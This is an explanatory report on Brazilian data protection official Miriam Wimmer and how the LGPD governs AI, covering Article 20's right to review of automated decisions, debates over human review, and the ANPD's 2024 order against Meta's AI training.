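# Miriam Wimmer on how Brazil's data protection law applies to AI

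## Miriam Wimmer, the LGPD and Article 20

Miriam Wimmer is a Brazilian legal scholar and civil servant who has sat on the board of Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, for almost all of its existence. In her academic work and rulings, she has treated Brazil's general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018), as already governing much of what AI systems do with information about people, whether or not Congress passes a law on AI. Her main article on the subject focuses on Article 20 of the LGPD, which lets people ask for a review of automated decisions about them.

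### Career

Wimmer came to data protection through telecommunications. Born in London in 1980, she studied law in Rio de Janeiro and worked for a law firm before winning a career post at Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, in 2006. She completed a doctorate in communication at the University of Brasília in 2012. According to *Parecer (SF) nº 15, de 2020*, the Senate report on her nomination to the ANPD (Wagner, 2020), in January 2011 Anatel lent her to the Ministry of Communications, where she ran a department for telecommunications services. She also represented the ministry in government talks on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on rights and duties online, and on the Justice Ministry's draft data protection law, a forerunner of the LGPD (Wagner, 2020).

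After a merger of ministries in 2016, Wimmer took over a directorate for digital policy. According to her IDP faculty profile, *Miriam Wimmer*, she coordinated the drafting of the Brazilian Strategy for Digital Transformation, the federal government's plan for the digital economy and digital public services. The Datasphere Initiative's biography, also titled *Miriam Wimmer*, lists AI among the subjects she made policy on in those years, when the science ministry was preparing Brazil's first AI strategy.

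She also teaches law at IDP, a law school in Brasília, and published her main article on AI as an IDP professor. She wrote the article, *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas* ("AI failures" and human intervention in automated decisions) (Wimmer and Doneda, 2021), with Danilo Doneda, a jurist who had helped to draft the LGPD. Wimmer had been a director for a year when it came out, but the article is scholarship and does not bind the ANPD. Wimmer and Doneda also say that they are not offering a definitive interpretation of Article 20.

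The LGPD gave the first five directors staggered terms of two to six years. Wimmer's two-year term, the shortest, ended on 6 November 2022 (IAPP, *ANPD seeks to fill director vacancy*), and she was out of office for some weeks. The Senate then approved her return by 44 votes to 1, and the official gazette published her four-year reappointment on 16 December (Senado Federal, *Mensagem (SF) n° 84, de 2022*, 2022).

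Wimmer's second term ends on 15 December 2026, according to Santiago (2026) in *Deadlock over key appointments unlikely to constrain Brazil's privacy watchdog*. Santiago expected temporary appointees to fill the gaps on the board if the government failed to name successors in time. The authority's first president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, left on 6 November. By the end of that month, another director, Iagê Zendron Miola, was signing orders as acting president, according to Queiroz (2026) in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*. Wimmer was still signing votes in May, and there is no public sign that she left early, so at the start of December 2026 she appears to still be a director, with less than two weeks to serve.

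### What the LGPD regulates

Before 2018, Brazil protected personal data piecemeal. Wimmer's October 2023 slides for the Chamber of Deputies, *Balanço dos primeiros três anos da ANPD*, listed the sources of protection: the constitution, the consumer code, the statutes on credit-history registers and on access to public information, the Marco Civil and sector-specific rules. She described the LGPD's model, by contrast, as "ex ante". Under it, an organisation must have a justification before it uses the data, as well as answering for harm afterwards. The constitution has listed the protection of personal data as a fundamental right since February 2022.

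Under the LGPD, personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable human being. The word "identifiable" makes the definition broad, so a customer number or location history counts if someone can trace it back to a person. Anonymised data fall outside the law unless someone could reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort. The data subject is the person the data are about. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it has most of the duties under the law. Processing means almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing, classifying, evaluating and deleting them.

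All processing needs a legal basis. Article 7 lists ten, including consent. A controller may also rely on a contract with the data subject, a legal duty, the protection of credit or its own legitimate interest. Legitimate interest requires no consent, but the controller must respect the data subject's rights and legitimate expectations. The list for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, politics, ethnicity, sex life or biometrics, is shorter and excludes legitimate interest.

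Having a legal basis is not enough, because the controller must also comply with the principles in Article 6. Four of these come up again and again with AI:

- **Purpose**: the controller processes data for legitimate, specific and explicit ends that it has told the data subject about, and does not later put them to an incompatible use.
- **Necessity**: it uses the minimum of data that the purpose requires.
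- **Transparency**: it gives data subjects clear, accurate and accessible information about the processing, within the limits of trade secrecy.
- **Non-discrimination**: it does not process data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory ends.

The LGPD does not mention artificial intelligence, but it applies to AI because AI systems can process personal data both when a developer trains them and when someone uses them to make decisions about people. For example, a bank might train a credit-scoring model on the repayment records of many thousands of past customers. Those customers are the data subjects, and they can ask which legal basis covers this new use of their records, whether it fits the purpose for which the bank collected the records, and whether anybody told them about it. Wimmer faced this kind of question in her 2024 vote on Meta's use of personal data to train AI.

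Once the model is running, the bank uses it to assess a new applicant and refuses a loan. The data subject is now the applicant, who may not appear in the training data. The relevant questions are why the model scored the applicant low, whether it discriminated, and who will review the case. The LGPD's general principles still apply, but Article 20 adds specific rights for this situation. Training the model on past customers' records does not by itself give those customers rights under Article 20, because the bank has made no decision about them. Article 20 would still apply to the bank if a developer had trained the model without any personal data, because the bank processes the applicant's data when it runs the model.

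### The authority that applies it

The ANPD writes rules under the LGPD, investigates, and imposes sanctions. Other regulators also work in this field. In *Voto nº 1/2026/GABDIR1/CD*, on an appeal about health data from thermal imaging, Wimmer (2026) recounted the staff's position that the ANPD's power to regulate the LGPD does not stop other public bodies from making sector-specific rules, such as those on medical records.

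That otherwise minor case also shows how the board works. Wimmer received the appeal by draw. As rapporteur, she wrote a reasoned vote proposing to reject it, and the three other directors joined her the same day. A director's vote gives that director's reasoning, and the outcome becomes a decision of the ANPD when a majority of the board supports it.

The authority had a weak start. President Michel Temer created it in December 2018 by Provisional Measure 869, a presidential act that had the force of law at once but would lapse unless Congress converted it into a statute. Congress did so in July 2019 with Law 13.853. The first directors took office only in November 2020. The authority was then part of the Presidency of the Republic, which was awkward because it had to supervise the government's own use of data. In 2022 it became an autarchy, a public body with its own legal personality and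 administrative autonomy, and in January 2023 the government attached it to the Ministry of Justice.

The latest change came on 17 September 2025, when Provisional Measure 1.317 made the ANPD a regulatory agency and renamed it from the National Data Protection Authority to the National Data Protection Agency, keeping the initials. On the same day the government enacted the ECA Digital, a statute on the protection of children online, and put the ANPD in charge of it. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 49/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, wrote that the ANPD must now follow the general law on regulatory agencies, including its requirements on impact analysis and public consultation in rulemaking, but that the authority's internal rules already contained much of this. The March 2026 decree on the agency's structure, Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), had a perhaps more tangible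 effect, moving 66 appointed posts to the ANPD.

It is debatable how much this has strengthened the agency. *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados* (Rodrigues and Carrara, 2026) describes the change as a mark of maturity that widens the agency's capacity to supervise. *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026) gives less favourable figures from the agency's own six-year review. Staff numbers rose from 50 in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, but most of these people are on loan from other bodies or on temporary contracts. The ANPD had finished eight of the 36 sanction proceedings it had opened since 2020. It had also completed or closed only two of the 19 items on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. The unfinished items include the rules on AI and the rules on data subjects' rights, which matter here because Article 20 is one of those rights.

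### Article 20, paragraph by paragraph

The opening clause of Article 20 gives data subjects the right to request a review of decisions "taken solely on the basis of automated processing of personal data" that affect their interests. The clause expressly includes decisions meant to define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality, so the refused loan is close to a typical case.

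This right to review applies only after a decision has been made, and only on request. The clause does not stop the bank from letting the model decide. Wimmer and Doneda point out that Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead starts by prohibiting solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and then allows exceptions. The Brazilian clause has a lower threshold, since it requires only that the decision affect the person's "interests", a word the LGPD does not define. It is just as unclear what counts as a "solely" automated decision. How far the right extends in practice depends on how both terms are interpreted.

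Paragraph 1 is the main textual support for what lawyers call the right to explanation. Whenever a data subject asks, the controller must provide clear and adequate information on the criteria and procedures behind the automated decision, though it may protect its commercial and industrial secrets. This exception could be a serious obstacle for the loan applicant, because a bank may well regard the variables in its scoring model, and their weights, as such secrets.

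Paragraph 2 partly addresses that problem. The ANPD may audit the automated processing for discriminatory aspects, but only if the controller has withheld the information on grounds of secrecy under paragraph 1. Even then, the agency has no duty to audit, and the power covers only discrimination, not inaccuracy, for example. The paragraph also does not entitle the applicant to see what the auditors find.

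### How the human reviewer disappeared

The article does not specify who or what must carry out the review. The August 2018 text gave a right to review "by a natural person", meaning a human being, but Provisional Measure 869, which also created the ANPD, deleted those words four months later.

When Congress converted the measure into law in 2019, it restored the human reviewer in a separate third paragraph, but with more hedged wording than before. A natural person was to carry out the review under rules set by the ANPD, which would take into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its processing operations.

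President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph. The official reasons, which Wimmer and Doneda reproduce, were all economic. The government argued that opening "any and every" solely automated decision to human review would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unviable. It said the requirement would also interfere with credit risk analysis and new business models in finance. Consumers would then get less credit on worse terms, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

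The reasoning for the veto fits the vetoed text poorly. The text required the ANPD to consider an organisation's size and the volume of its processing, which arguably left room for lighter duties on the start-ups that the veto was meant to protect. The concern about credit is stronger, since lenders score many applicants and human review costs money. But the paragraph required a human only when a data subject had asked for a review, and far fewer people are likely to ask for one than are scored by a bank.

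Wimmer and Doneda make a different criticism, which applies to Congress's wording as much as to the veto. The criteria in the vetoed paragraph were essentially those of business and economics. They concerned the organisation and the burden on it, not the decision's effect on the person, although a right to review is usually justified as protecting individual autonomy. Under such a rule, a small clinic might not have had to provide human review of a software decision about someone's treatment, while a large retailer would have had to provide it for a complaint about a discount.

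The veto stood, so Article 20 has no third paragraph. The current text neither requires nor rules out a human reviewer. As of October 2026, the ANPD had not finished its regulation on data subjects' rights, which might settle the point.

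## When an automated decision needs explanation or human review

Article 20 does not define "decision", "solely" or "interests". A bank's refusal of a loan is a decision, but it is less clear whether the credit score behind the refusal is one too, or whether an online shop makes a decision about a customer each time its software picks an advertisement. It is also unclear whether loan refusals are "solely" automated if an employee confirms four hundred a day with one click each, since a person takes part in every refusal but can give each one little attention. Wimmer and Doneda ask whether even the most trivial of "interests" would be enough to give someone a right to review.

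### The European comparison

The prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, whereas Article 20 of the Brazilian law provides only for a "review".

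European law therefore gives stronger protection against fewer decisions. A rejected mortgage applicant would probably be better off under the GDPR. Someone with a smaller complaint, such as being automatically refused a discount by a shop, may have a right to review only in Brazil.

European regulators have also defined the vague terms more precisely. Wimmer and Doneda draw on 2018 guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. Under the guidance, a decision is "solely" automated if no person exercises meaningful oversight, and a controller cannot avoid the rule by adding a token human. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. An effect is significant if it seriously alters someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it is long-lasting or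 permanent, or if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The guidance does not bind Brazil, but the ANPD could adopt its definition of "solely" almost unchanged. Its definition of significance is harder to adopt because Article 20 does not require a significant effect.

### Explanation and review

When an automated system refuses a loan, explaining the decision means telling the applicant which criteria and procedures led to it, while reviewing the decision means reconsidering it and possibly reversing it. A bank could do either without the other. It could explain the refusal but not reconsider it, or run the application again and send a second refusal without saying why.

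Wimmer and Doneda treat the rights to explanation and review as distinct but argue that each needs the other. Software can generate an explanation without human participation, and that explanation lets a person understand and control the decision. Without it, an applicant who asks for a review has to guess what to contest. They argue that a review, in turn, is legitimate only if it sets out the criteria behind its result, which is already a kind of explanation, so a second unexplained refusal would not be a proper review.

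Review also differs from the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Almada and Maranhão (2023), in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, give the example of software that screens CVs. The software may reject a candidate unfairly or unlawfully even if every fact it has about them is accurate. That candidate has no data to correct, but a review can examine how the software used those facts to reach the rejection.

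In Europe, scholars have disputed whether a right to explanation exists. The GDPR mentions one in a recital, part of its non-binding preamble, but not in Article 22. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Some scholars derive a right to explanation from Article 15, while others find only a limited right to know how the system works in general. Brazil largely avoided this dispute by putting the duty to give information in Article 20 itself. How much detail the controller must give, and how much it can withhold as a trade secret, remains unsettled.

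A duty to explain can also limit which systems an organisation may use. In a 2018 ruling that Wimmer and Doneda cite, France's Constitutional Council held that a public authority must be able to explain to a person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it processed their data. The authority therefore could not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The LGPD has no equivalent rule.

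### The argument for human intervention

Since the laws say so little about when a person must be involved, Wimmer and Doneda look for criteria in the ways AI goes wrong. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI systems fail through error and bias. Programming mistakes, poor training data and spurious correlations lead to wrong results, and a system trained on records of past discrimination tends to repeat it.
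2. AI systems also fail when someone gives them a decision that turns on contested values, or on human qualities such as compassion.
3. Better data and code can reduce error and bias, but they do not settle contested values. A decision may therefore need a human even where the error rate is acceptable.
4. The ethical aim is to have decisions that are legitimate, trustworthy, fair and understandable to human beings. Human intervention serves that aim, and so do other safeguards.
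5. How much human intervention a decision needs therefore varies, and human review is not indispensable in every case.

The article opens with a case of simple error. In 2020 the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle installed cameras that used AI to follow the ball, but they repeatedly followed the referee's bald head instead. Nobody disputes that the cameras should have followed the ball, and an engineer could in principle fix the fault.

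Delegating a value-laden decision is a "failure" only in a loose sense, because the system may work exactly as its designers intended. Wimmer and Doneda use the example of a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing one of three people: its passenger, a child or an old person. They cite the Moral Machine experiment, a large international survey in which the answers people found acceptable varied considerably between countries. They also discuss autonomous weapons, the subject of a separate chapter by Wimmer. Even if such a weapon complied with the laws of war as well as a soldier does, whether people should be so distant from the choice of target would remain an open question.

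Wimmer writes in the introduction that human involvement can be "an ethical component in itself", which is in some tension with her conclusion that human review is instrumental, a means to decisions with the right qualities. If it is only a means, a good enough substitute should always be acceptable. The most charitable reading is probably that substitutes can work where the worry is error or bias, but that some decisions about contested values are legitimate only if a person is involved.

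### Two tests and three mitigating factors

Wimmer and Doneda propose two tests for whether, when and how a human should intervene, and either can be a reason to involve one. The first is based on the risks and consequences for the people and groups affected, including the effect on fundamental rights, the danger of discrimination and whether anyone can undo the result. The second is based on the nature of the decision, including whether "right" and "wrong" are subjective or whether the decision depends on perceptions or values that a machine cannot know.

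A right to have a decision reviewed is of little use when nobody can reverse the decision's effects, so in such cases a person has to be involved before the decision takes effect, or throughout the system's life. An impact assessment, which examines a system's likely effects on people's rights, can help identify these cases. It may also reveal risks that no reviewer can fix, such as the collection of too much data.

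Automated decisions can involve humans to different degrees. Wimmer and Doneda compare an aircraft that flies itself with no pilot, one that does so under a pilot's supervision, and one that automates only take-off and landing. They also doubt that people can always review automated decisions effectively. The system may be too opaque for a reviewer to spot its mistakes, or it may make more decisions than anyone could check. And because many people believe that machines are more accurate than humans, a reviewer who wants to depart from the machine's answer may find it unreasonably hard to justify doing so.

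Three factors can justify a lighter form of human intervention:

- **Transparency and explainability.** A system with predictable, understandable results raises fewer problems than one in which nobody can tell which information was decisive. Techniques for explaining complex models can narrow the gap, for instance by comparing a decision with plausible alternatives.
- **Low impact on fundamental rights.** With a low enough impact, and good transparency, a controller might not need direct human intervention at all. At the other end of the scale, Wimmer and Doneda would advise against using automated decisions.
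- **The person's own control over the system.** Someone who can set filters or change the weight of particular criteria has less need of a reviewer.

The last of these is the weakest, and Wimmer and Doneda acknowledge that it can shift responsibility onto the user. They also suggest that a decision might no longer be "solely" automated if the user has effective control over it. This looks risky, since a company could then try to avoid Article 20 by offering its customers a settings menu.

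### A refused loan and a hospital bed

The refused loan illustrates how the tests might apply, though it is not one of Wimmer and Doneda's worked examples. The consequences can be serious, since someone may lose a home and the model may reproduce discrimination in past lending data. But the bank can usually reverse a refusal by granting the loan, even if the delay does some harm. Whether an applicant will repay is mostly a factual prediction, which the bank can later check against what borrowers do. The decision also involves value judgements, such as whether it is fair to use a person's postcode, but these mostly concern the model's design and apply to every applicant alike.

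This suggests that review after the decision is usually enough, and that a human should conduct it when the applicant gives some reason to suspect discrimination or has circumstances that the model ignores. For a small overdraft, an automated recheck with a clear explanation might be enough. An automated recheck would be harder to justify for a mortgage, or for a model that the bank cannot explain. A bank that withholds its criteria as trade secrets would also have a weaker case for doing without a human, because it would lose much of the benefit of the transparency factor.

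Wimmer and Doneda briefly mention hospital beds as an example, alongside prison sentences and medical treatment. Suppose that software assigns the last intensive-care bed. The patient who does not get it may die, so a later review is useless. People also disagree about whether to favour the patient most likely to survive, the youngest or the one who arrived first. The mitigating factors do little here, because the impact is extremely high and an unconscious patient has no control over the system. Publishing the criteria would help, but relatives could fully understand them and still object that no person had made the choice.

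Under both tests, a human should therefore be involved before the decision takes effect. Article 20 provides only for review afterwards, so it does not require this. In cases like this, the 2021 criteria are better understood as advice to hospitals, regulators and legislators than as an interpretation of the law's current text.

### Can machines know contested values?

The test based on the nature of the decision rests on the assumption that some values are "a princípio" unknowable by machines. The Portuguese phrase strictly means "at first", but many writers use it for "in principle", so the claim may be weaker than a translation suggests. The supporting remarks on what AI can do date from 2021. Wimmer and Doneda cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that logical reasoning is easier for computers than perception or movement, and say that it is easier to teach a computer chess than to teach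 it to recognise nuances in a tone of voice. Current models recognise tone, humour and cultural context far better than those of 2021 did, so a rule that required human review because machines cannot do these things would already be weakly justified.

The argument works without such a strong premise. Even if a model could predict very accurately what Brazilians, or any one patient's family, would think about the last bed, the question of whose view should prevail would remain. Wimmer and Doneda ask whether it is legitimate to delegate certain decisions entirely to a system with acceptable error rates, and they treat whether machines "think" as secondary. This version of the argument is about who has the authority to decide and who answers for the result, so progress in AI does not refute it.

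"Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported a study, published in *Science* that month, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. If accuracy were the only reason for human review, these results would count against it. A doctor who replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed would bring accuracy down to the doctor's level. A doctor who studied the system's reasoning before disagreeing might do better, but that would support this particular kind of review and hardly human review in general.

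Diagnosis, though, usually has a correct answer. Better diagnoses would make the survival estimates for the last bed more accurate, but the hospital would still have to decide how much weight to give survival, and a patient would still have to decide whether some extra months of life are worth a painful treatment. The 2021 argument therefore holds for fewer decisions than the article's language suggests, though they include some of the most serious ones.

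It is less clear that the reviewer should be a doctor at the bedside. Doctors have no special authority to settle a dispute that divides the public, and they may settle it differently from one another. It may be better to agree on the criteria openly in advance and make a named person accountable for how the hospital applies them. Wimmer and Doneda's framework permits this because it allows human intervention at any stage of a system's life. They also cite UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which calls for humans to make the final decision in matters of life and death but counts public oversight as a form of human oversight.

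### A more permissive reading

Almada and Maranhão read Article 20 as friendlier to automation. If the law lets people request a review of automated decisions, they argue, it must assume that controllers may make such decisions, provided that they have a legal basis and comply with the rest of the LGPD. They describe this implied permission as a right of the controller, which is stronger than a mere absence of prohibition. They also conclude from the veto of the human reviewer that lawmakers rejected a general rule of human review. (More members of both houses voted to restore the reviewer than to leave it out, but they fell short of the absolute majority needed to override a veto.)

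Almada and Maranhão still think the ANPD could require a human reviewer in specific cases, because Article 46 of the LGPD lets it set minimum technical standards to protect data against unlawful or inadequate processing. In their view, it could do so only where automated review is not feasible, and the requirement would lose its legal basis once technology made automated review possible. In 2023 they did not expect that to happen soon, since automated review worked only for particularly simple tasks, partly because it was hard to be sure that a reviewing system did more than confirm the original output.

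They doubt that the ANPD could exempt low-impact decisions from review, because Article 20 covers any legally protected interest, though the agency could allow a simpler procedure. They also argue that a credit score is open to review even when a human makes the final lending decision, since Article 20 expressly includes decisions that define a person's credit profile.

Almada and Maranhão treat human review as a substitute for missing technology, so the case for it should weaken as AI improves. Wimmer and Doneda argue that some decisions would still need a human however well the machine performed. The current text of the law better supports Almada and Maranhão's view that no general right to a human reviewer exists, but their time limit on human review is less convincing. Under Article 46, the ANPD is to consider the state of technology, but also the nature of the data, the characteristics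 of the processing and the LGPD's principles, which include non-discrimination. These other factors could justify a human reviewer for some decisions even after automated review became feasible. A bigger weakness, both for the time limit and for any alternative to it, is the reliance on Article 46, which deals mainly with data security and is an awkward place to find rules on who reviews a loan decision.

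### The ANPD's unfinished rule

The ANPD asked the public these questions in a consultation on AI that ran from 6 November 2024 to 24 January 2025. It received 124 contributions, half of them from individuals and a quarter from private companies. A staff summary, ANPD (2025), describes where respondents agreed and disagreed without taking a position on the authority's behalf.

Respondents broadly agreed that human participation must be meaningful to take a decision outside Article 20, and that a person who only endorses the algorithm's result does not count. They split over most of the rest:

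- **Who reviews.** Some wanted a human for any automated decision that affects someone's life. Others replied that the LGPD does not require one, that human reviewers have biases of their own, and that the cost could make some businesses unviable.
- **Which interests count.** Some would confine review to high-risk decisions with legal or similar effects, and leave out profiling for targeted advertising. Others saw no such limit in the law.
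- **What counts as a decision.** Two contributions wanted to include intermediate steps that influence a later decision, as a credit score does. Others said that such steps have no effect on anyone.
- **Generative AI.** Some argued that a model which merely predicts the next word makes no decision.

The argument about generative AI rests on a confusion between the tool and its use. If an employer uses a language model to score CVs and automatically rejects candidates with low scores, the rejection is a decision whatever technique produced the scores.

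The summary also reports a consensus that human review is necessary when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This is hard to reconcile with its statement, under the same question, that some respondents thought automated review could be sufficient. The consensus may well have been about good practice more than legal duty.

The ANPD had planned to follow the consultation with parameters for interpreting Article 20, as part of the still unfinished AI item on its 2025–2026 agenda. In October 2025, ANPD staff called for revising the agenda after the new law on children's online safety gave the agency more work.

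The ANPD (2026) invited comments from 1 September to 16 October on its draft *Agenda Regulatória* for 2027 and 2028, which addresses Article 20 in two items. The first is a regulation on data subjects' rights in general, including procedures and deadlines for requests, and is due for final approval in the first half of 2027. The second, the last of the agenda's 17 items, is specifically about the review of automated decisions and covers due process, transparency and the criteria for any requirement of human intervention. The draft schedules an impact analysis for this item in the first half of 2028 and a public consultation in the second half, but gives no date for final approval.

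On that timetable, loan applicants could learn in 2027 how to request a review and how long the bank has to answer, but might have to wait until at least 2029 for a rule on whether a human must conduct the review. According to the draft, higher courts have already ruled on automated decisions, including in cases about ride-hailing apps, so judges may settle parts of the question first. Wimmer's current term on the board ends before either rule is due for a vote.

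## Legal basis and transparency when personal data train AI

Training a model usually involves no decision under Article 20, so people whose data are used for training have to rely on the rest of the LGPD, mainly its rules on legal basis and transparency. As a director of the ANPD, Wimmer applied these rules to generative AI in a case about Meta. On 2 July 2024, the ANPD's board adopted the reasoning of her Vote 11/2024 and ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train generative AI in Brazil.

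Two commentaries set out that reasoning in detail. *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, by Lima and Augustini, goes through the vote by paragraph number. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* summarises the vote and the ANPD's later decisions in English. The two commentaries agree on most points, but not on children's data.

### The new privacy policy and the order

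According to Lima and Augustini, Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide on 22 May 2024. It planned to train its generative model, Llama 3, on what people published on Facebook and Instagram, including text, captions, photos and videos, but not on private messages. The change was to take effect in Brazil on 26 June. In a complaint dated that day, Idec (2024), a Brazilian consumer group, told the ANPD and two other federal bodies that Meta had neither specified a purpose nor obtained users' consent.

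According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ANPD opened its inspection on its own initiative, but Idec credits its own complaint for the order. In a staff note on outside groups' requests to join the case, ANPD (2025) confirms that it received the complaint but does not say whether the complaint prompted the order. When the ANPD issued the order, Meta had already suspended the same plan in the European Union, on 14 June, after Ireland's data protection regulator objected.

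The ANPD's order was a preventive measure, which urgently stops a practice before the investigation ends. It gave Meta five working days to prove that it had complied. The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about $8,800) a day, according to VCPost's *Brazil Orders Meta to Cease Using Personal Data for AI Training* (2024). Congresso em Foco reported Wimmer as saying that the Superior Court of Justice had used the same amount in cases involving Meta. A year of fines would have totaled roughly $3.2 million, a small sum for a company with 102 million Facebook accounts in Brazil alone.

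### The balancing test

Meta's legal basis was legitimate interest, which allows a company to use the data of everyone who does not object, rather than only the data of people who consent.

In exchange, the controller has to justify itself. Lima and Augustini describe a test with three conditions, all of which it must meet:

1. The controller or a third party has a legitimate interest.
2. The processing is necessary to achieve that interest.
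3. The data subjects' fundamental rights and freedoms do not outweigh it.

Building a generative model is a lawful commercial aim, so the first condition need not be a serious obstacle if the company describes the aim precisely. According to Lima and Augustini, the vote found Meta's assessment insufficient, broad and vague. A vague purpose also makes the second condition impossible to assess, since nobody can say how much data is required for just "training AI".

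The principle of necessity is difficult to apply even when a company is precise. Models generally improve with more data, so on a loose reading "necessary" would cover everything the company can collect. On a strict reading, the company would have to show that it could not get an adequate model with less personal data, or none. According to the vote, there were signs that Meta had not respected the principle, but the vote did not settle which reading is right. The ANPD's first question in its later consultation on AI was how to reconcile training on massive quantities of personal data with the principle of necessity, so it evidently still considered the matter open.

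The posts being public didn't help Meta much either, because public posts are still personal data. The LGPD allows new uses of data that people have made public, but only for legitimate and specific purposes, and only if the controller respects their rights and the law's principles.

### Sensitive data in ordinary posts

Wimmer's first objection was that legitimate interest is not a legal basis for processing sensitive data. People's photos, recordings, videos and texts can reveal their politics, religion or sexuality, and to the extent that they do, Meta needed one of the legal bases in Article 11. These are consent and a short list of special cases, such as legal obligations, public policies, studies by research bodies, health care and fraud prevention. None of the special cases obviously fits a social media company training a commercial model, which leaves consent.

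This is the most far-reaching part of the vote. Any large collection of social media posts will include people at church, at demonstrations and in hospital beds. If all of these count as sensitive data, a developer must either ask for consent or reliably filter out such posts, and filtering would itself mean classifying posts by religion, politics and health. Neither better notice nor an easier way to opt out would solve the problem.

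A developer could argue that a holiday photo taken outside a church is not religious data unless someone uses it to infer the person's religion, which is not the aim of training. Article 11 gives this argument limited support. It extends the stricter rules to processing that "reveals" sensitive data and may harm the data subject. Whether training reveals anything depends partly on what the finished model can output about identifiable people, so the answer may vary by model. Wimmer did not need to decide this in July 2024, because a preventive measure requires only a sufficiently serious risk.

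### What users could expect

The second objection concerned users' legitimate expectations, which Article 10 protects, and it applied even if Meta had kept every sensitive post out of the training data. Wimmer reasoned that people had posted mainly to keep in touch with friends and family, often years before the policy changed, and could not have expected Meta to train generative AI on their posts. Someone who uploaded wedding photos in 2012 is an example.

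The argument is strongest for old posts. Someone who posts after being told about the training can hardly be surprised by it, although announcing a use of data should not be enough to make it legitimate. Lima and Augustini point out that expectations also depend on the setting in which people shared the data and on their relationship with the company. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the decision did not address whether it matters if the public data came from Meta's own platforms or from elsewhere on the internet. Expectations could well differ, since a person who has never used Facebook has no relationship with Meta.

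### Notice and the eight steps

The vote also found a transparency problem that would have remained even if legitimate interest had been a valid basis. Meta had told its European users about the change through emails and app notifications, but Brazilian users had to find it in Meta's online privacy centre. ANPD staff argued that this worsened the information imbalance between the company and the public, especially for people without accounts whose data might appear in other people's posts.

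Opting out was also harder in Brazil. Europeans could reach a short form in three clicks. Brazilians on Instagram had to complete eight steps: open a menu from their profile, scroll down to "About", choose the privacy policy, open a second menu, select "Other policies and articles", find the page on generative AI, find the link to the right to object in its text, and fill in a form that asked for a reason.

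Wimmer could rely on the ANPD's earlier advice, so Meta could not easily claim that the standard was new. In 2021, when it examined a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy, the ANPD recommended that Meta explain prominently in the policy itself how data subjects could exercise their rights. Its guide on cookies also called for simple, intuitive controls.

Lima and Augustini base the opt-out on Article 18, which lets people object to processing that does not rely on consent. But as worded, that article covers only cases where the controller has failed to comply with the LGPD, so a company that met every other requirement could argue that it owed nobody an opt-out. The balancing test is probably the better justification, because an easy way to refuse reduces the burden on data subjects and so makes the company's interest more likely to prevail.

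Meta had already built the notifications and the shorter form for Europe, which is good evidence that it could have done better in Brazil. But the Irish regulator had objected to the European version too, so the comparison doesn't show that using them in Brazil would have been enough.

### Children's data

Article 14 of the LGPD requires any processing of children's and adolescents' data to serve their best interests. Meta's policy did not explain how AI training would benefit them and included no measures to reduce the risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ANPD expects a controller, under its guide on legitimate interest, to document how it understood the child's best interest, how it weighed that against its own interest, and why the processing would not affect children disproportionately or expose them to excessive risk.

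Lima and Augustini describe a stricter rule, in which the LGPD requires specific consent from a parent or guardian to process children's data. They say Wimmer found too little evidence that Meta had obtained this consent. The Future of Privacy Forum instead says that a controller may rely on legitimate interest if the processing is in the child's best interest. The Forum's account fits the ANPD's guide better, because the guide's method for weighing a child's interest against the controller's would be pointless if parental consent were the only legal basis. Meta had a problem under either rule, because it had shown neither consent nor a benefit to children.

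### Strong indications and an urgent risk

Data Privacy Brasil's *Décisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024) quotes the vote as finding "strong indications" ("fortes indícios") that legitimate interest did not cover the training. The vote gave three alternative grounds: the sensitive data, the users' expectations, and the principles of purpose and necessity. The board was deciding whether to stop the training while the ANPD investigated, not whether Meta had broken the law, which would need a fuller examination of the evidence and of Meta's defence.

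The other requirement was urgency. Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data*, a law firm's summary, quotes the vote on the "imminent risk" of serious damage that would be irreparable or difficult to repair. This argument is persuasive for AI training because removing what a model has learned from a photo is much harder than deleting the photo from a database. A ruling after training may therefore do little for the people concerned.

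Meta said that its policy complied with Brazilian law and that users could opt out. It called the order a step backwards for innovation and competition in AI development, and said the order would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. Users could indeed opt out, but the objection was that Meta had made this difficult. The claim about innovation is legally relevant because benefits to users and third parties can count in the balancing test, though Meta would still have had to show that it needed these particular data to deliver them. Wimmer told journalists that the ANPD did not want to prevent innovation, but that innovation could not come "at any cost" to fundamental rights.

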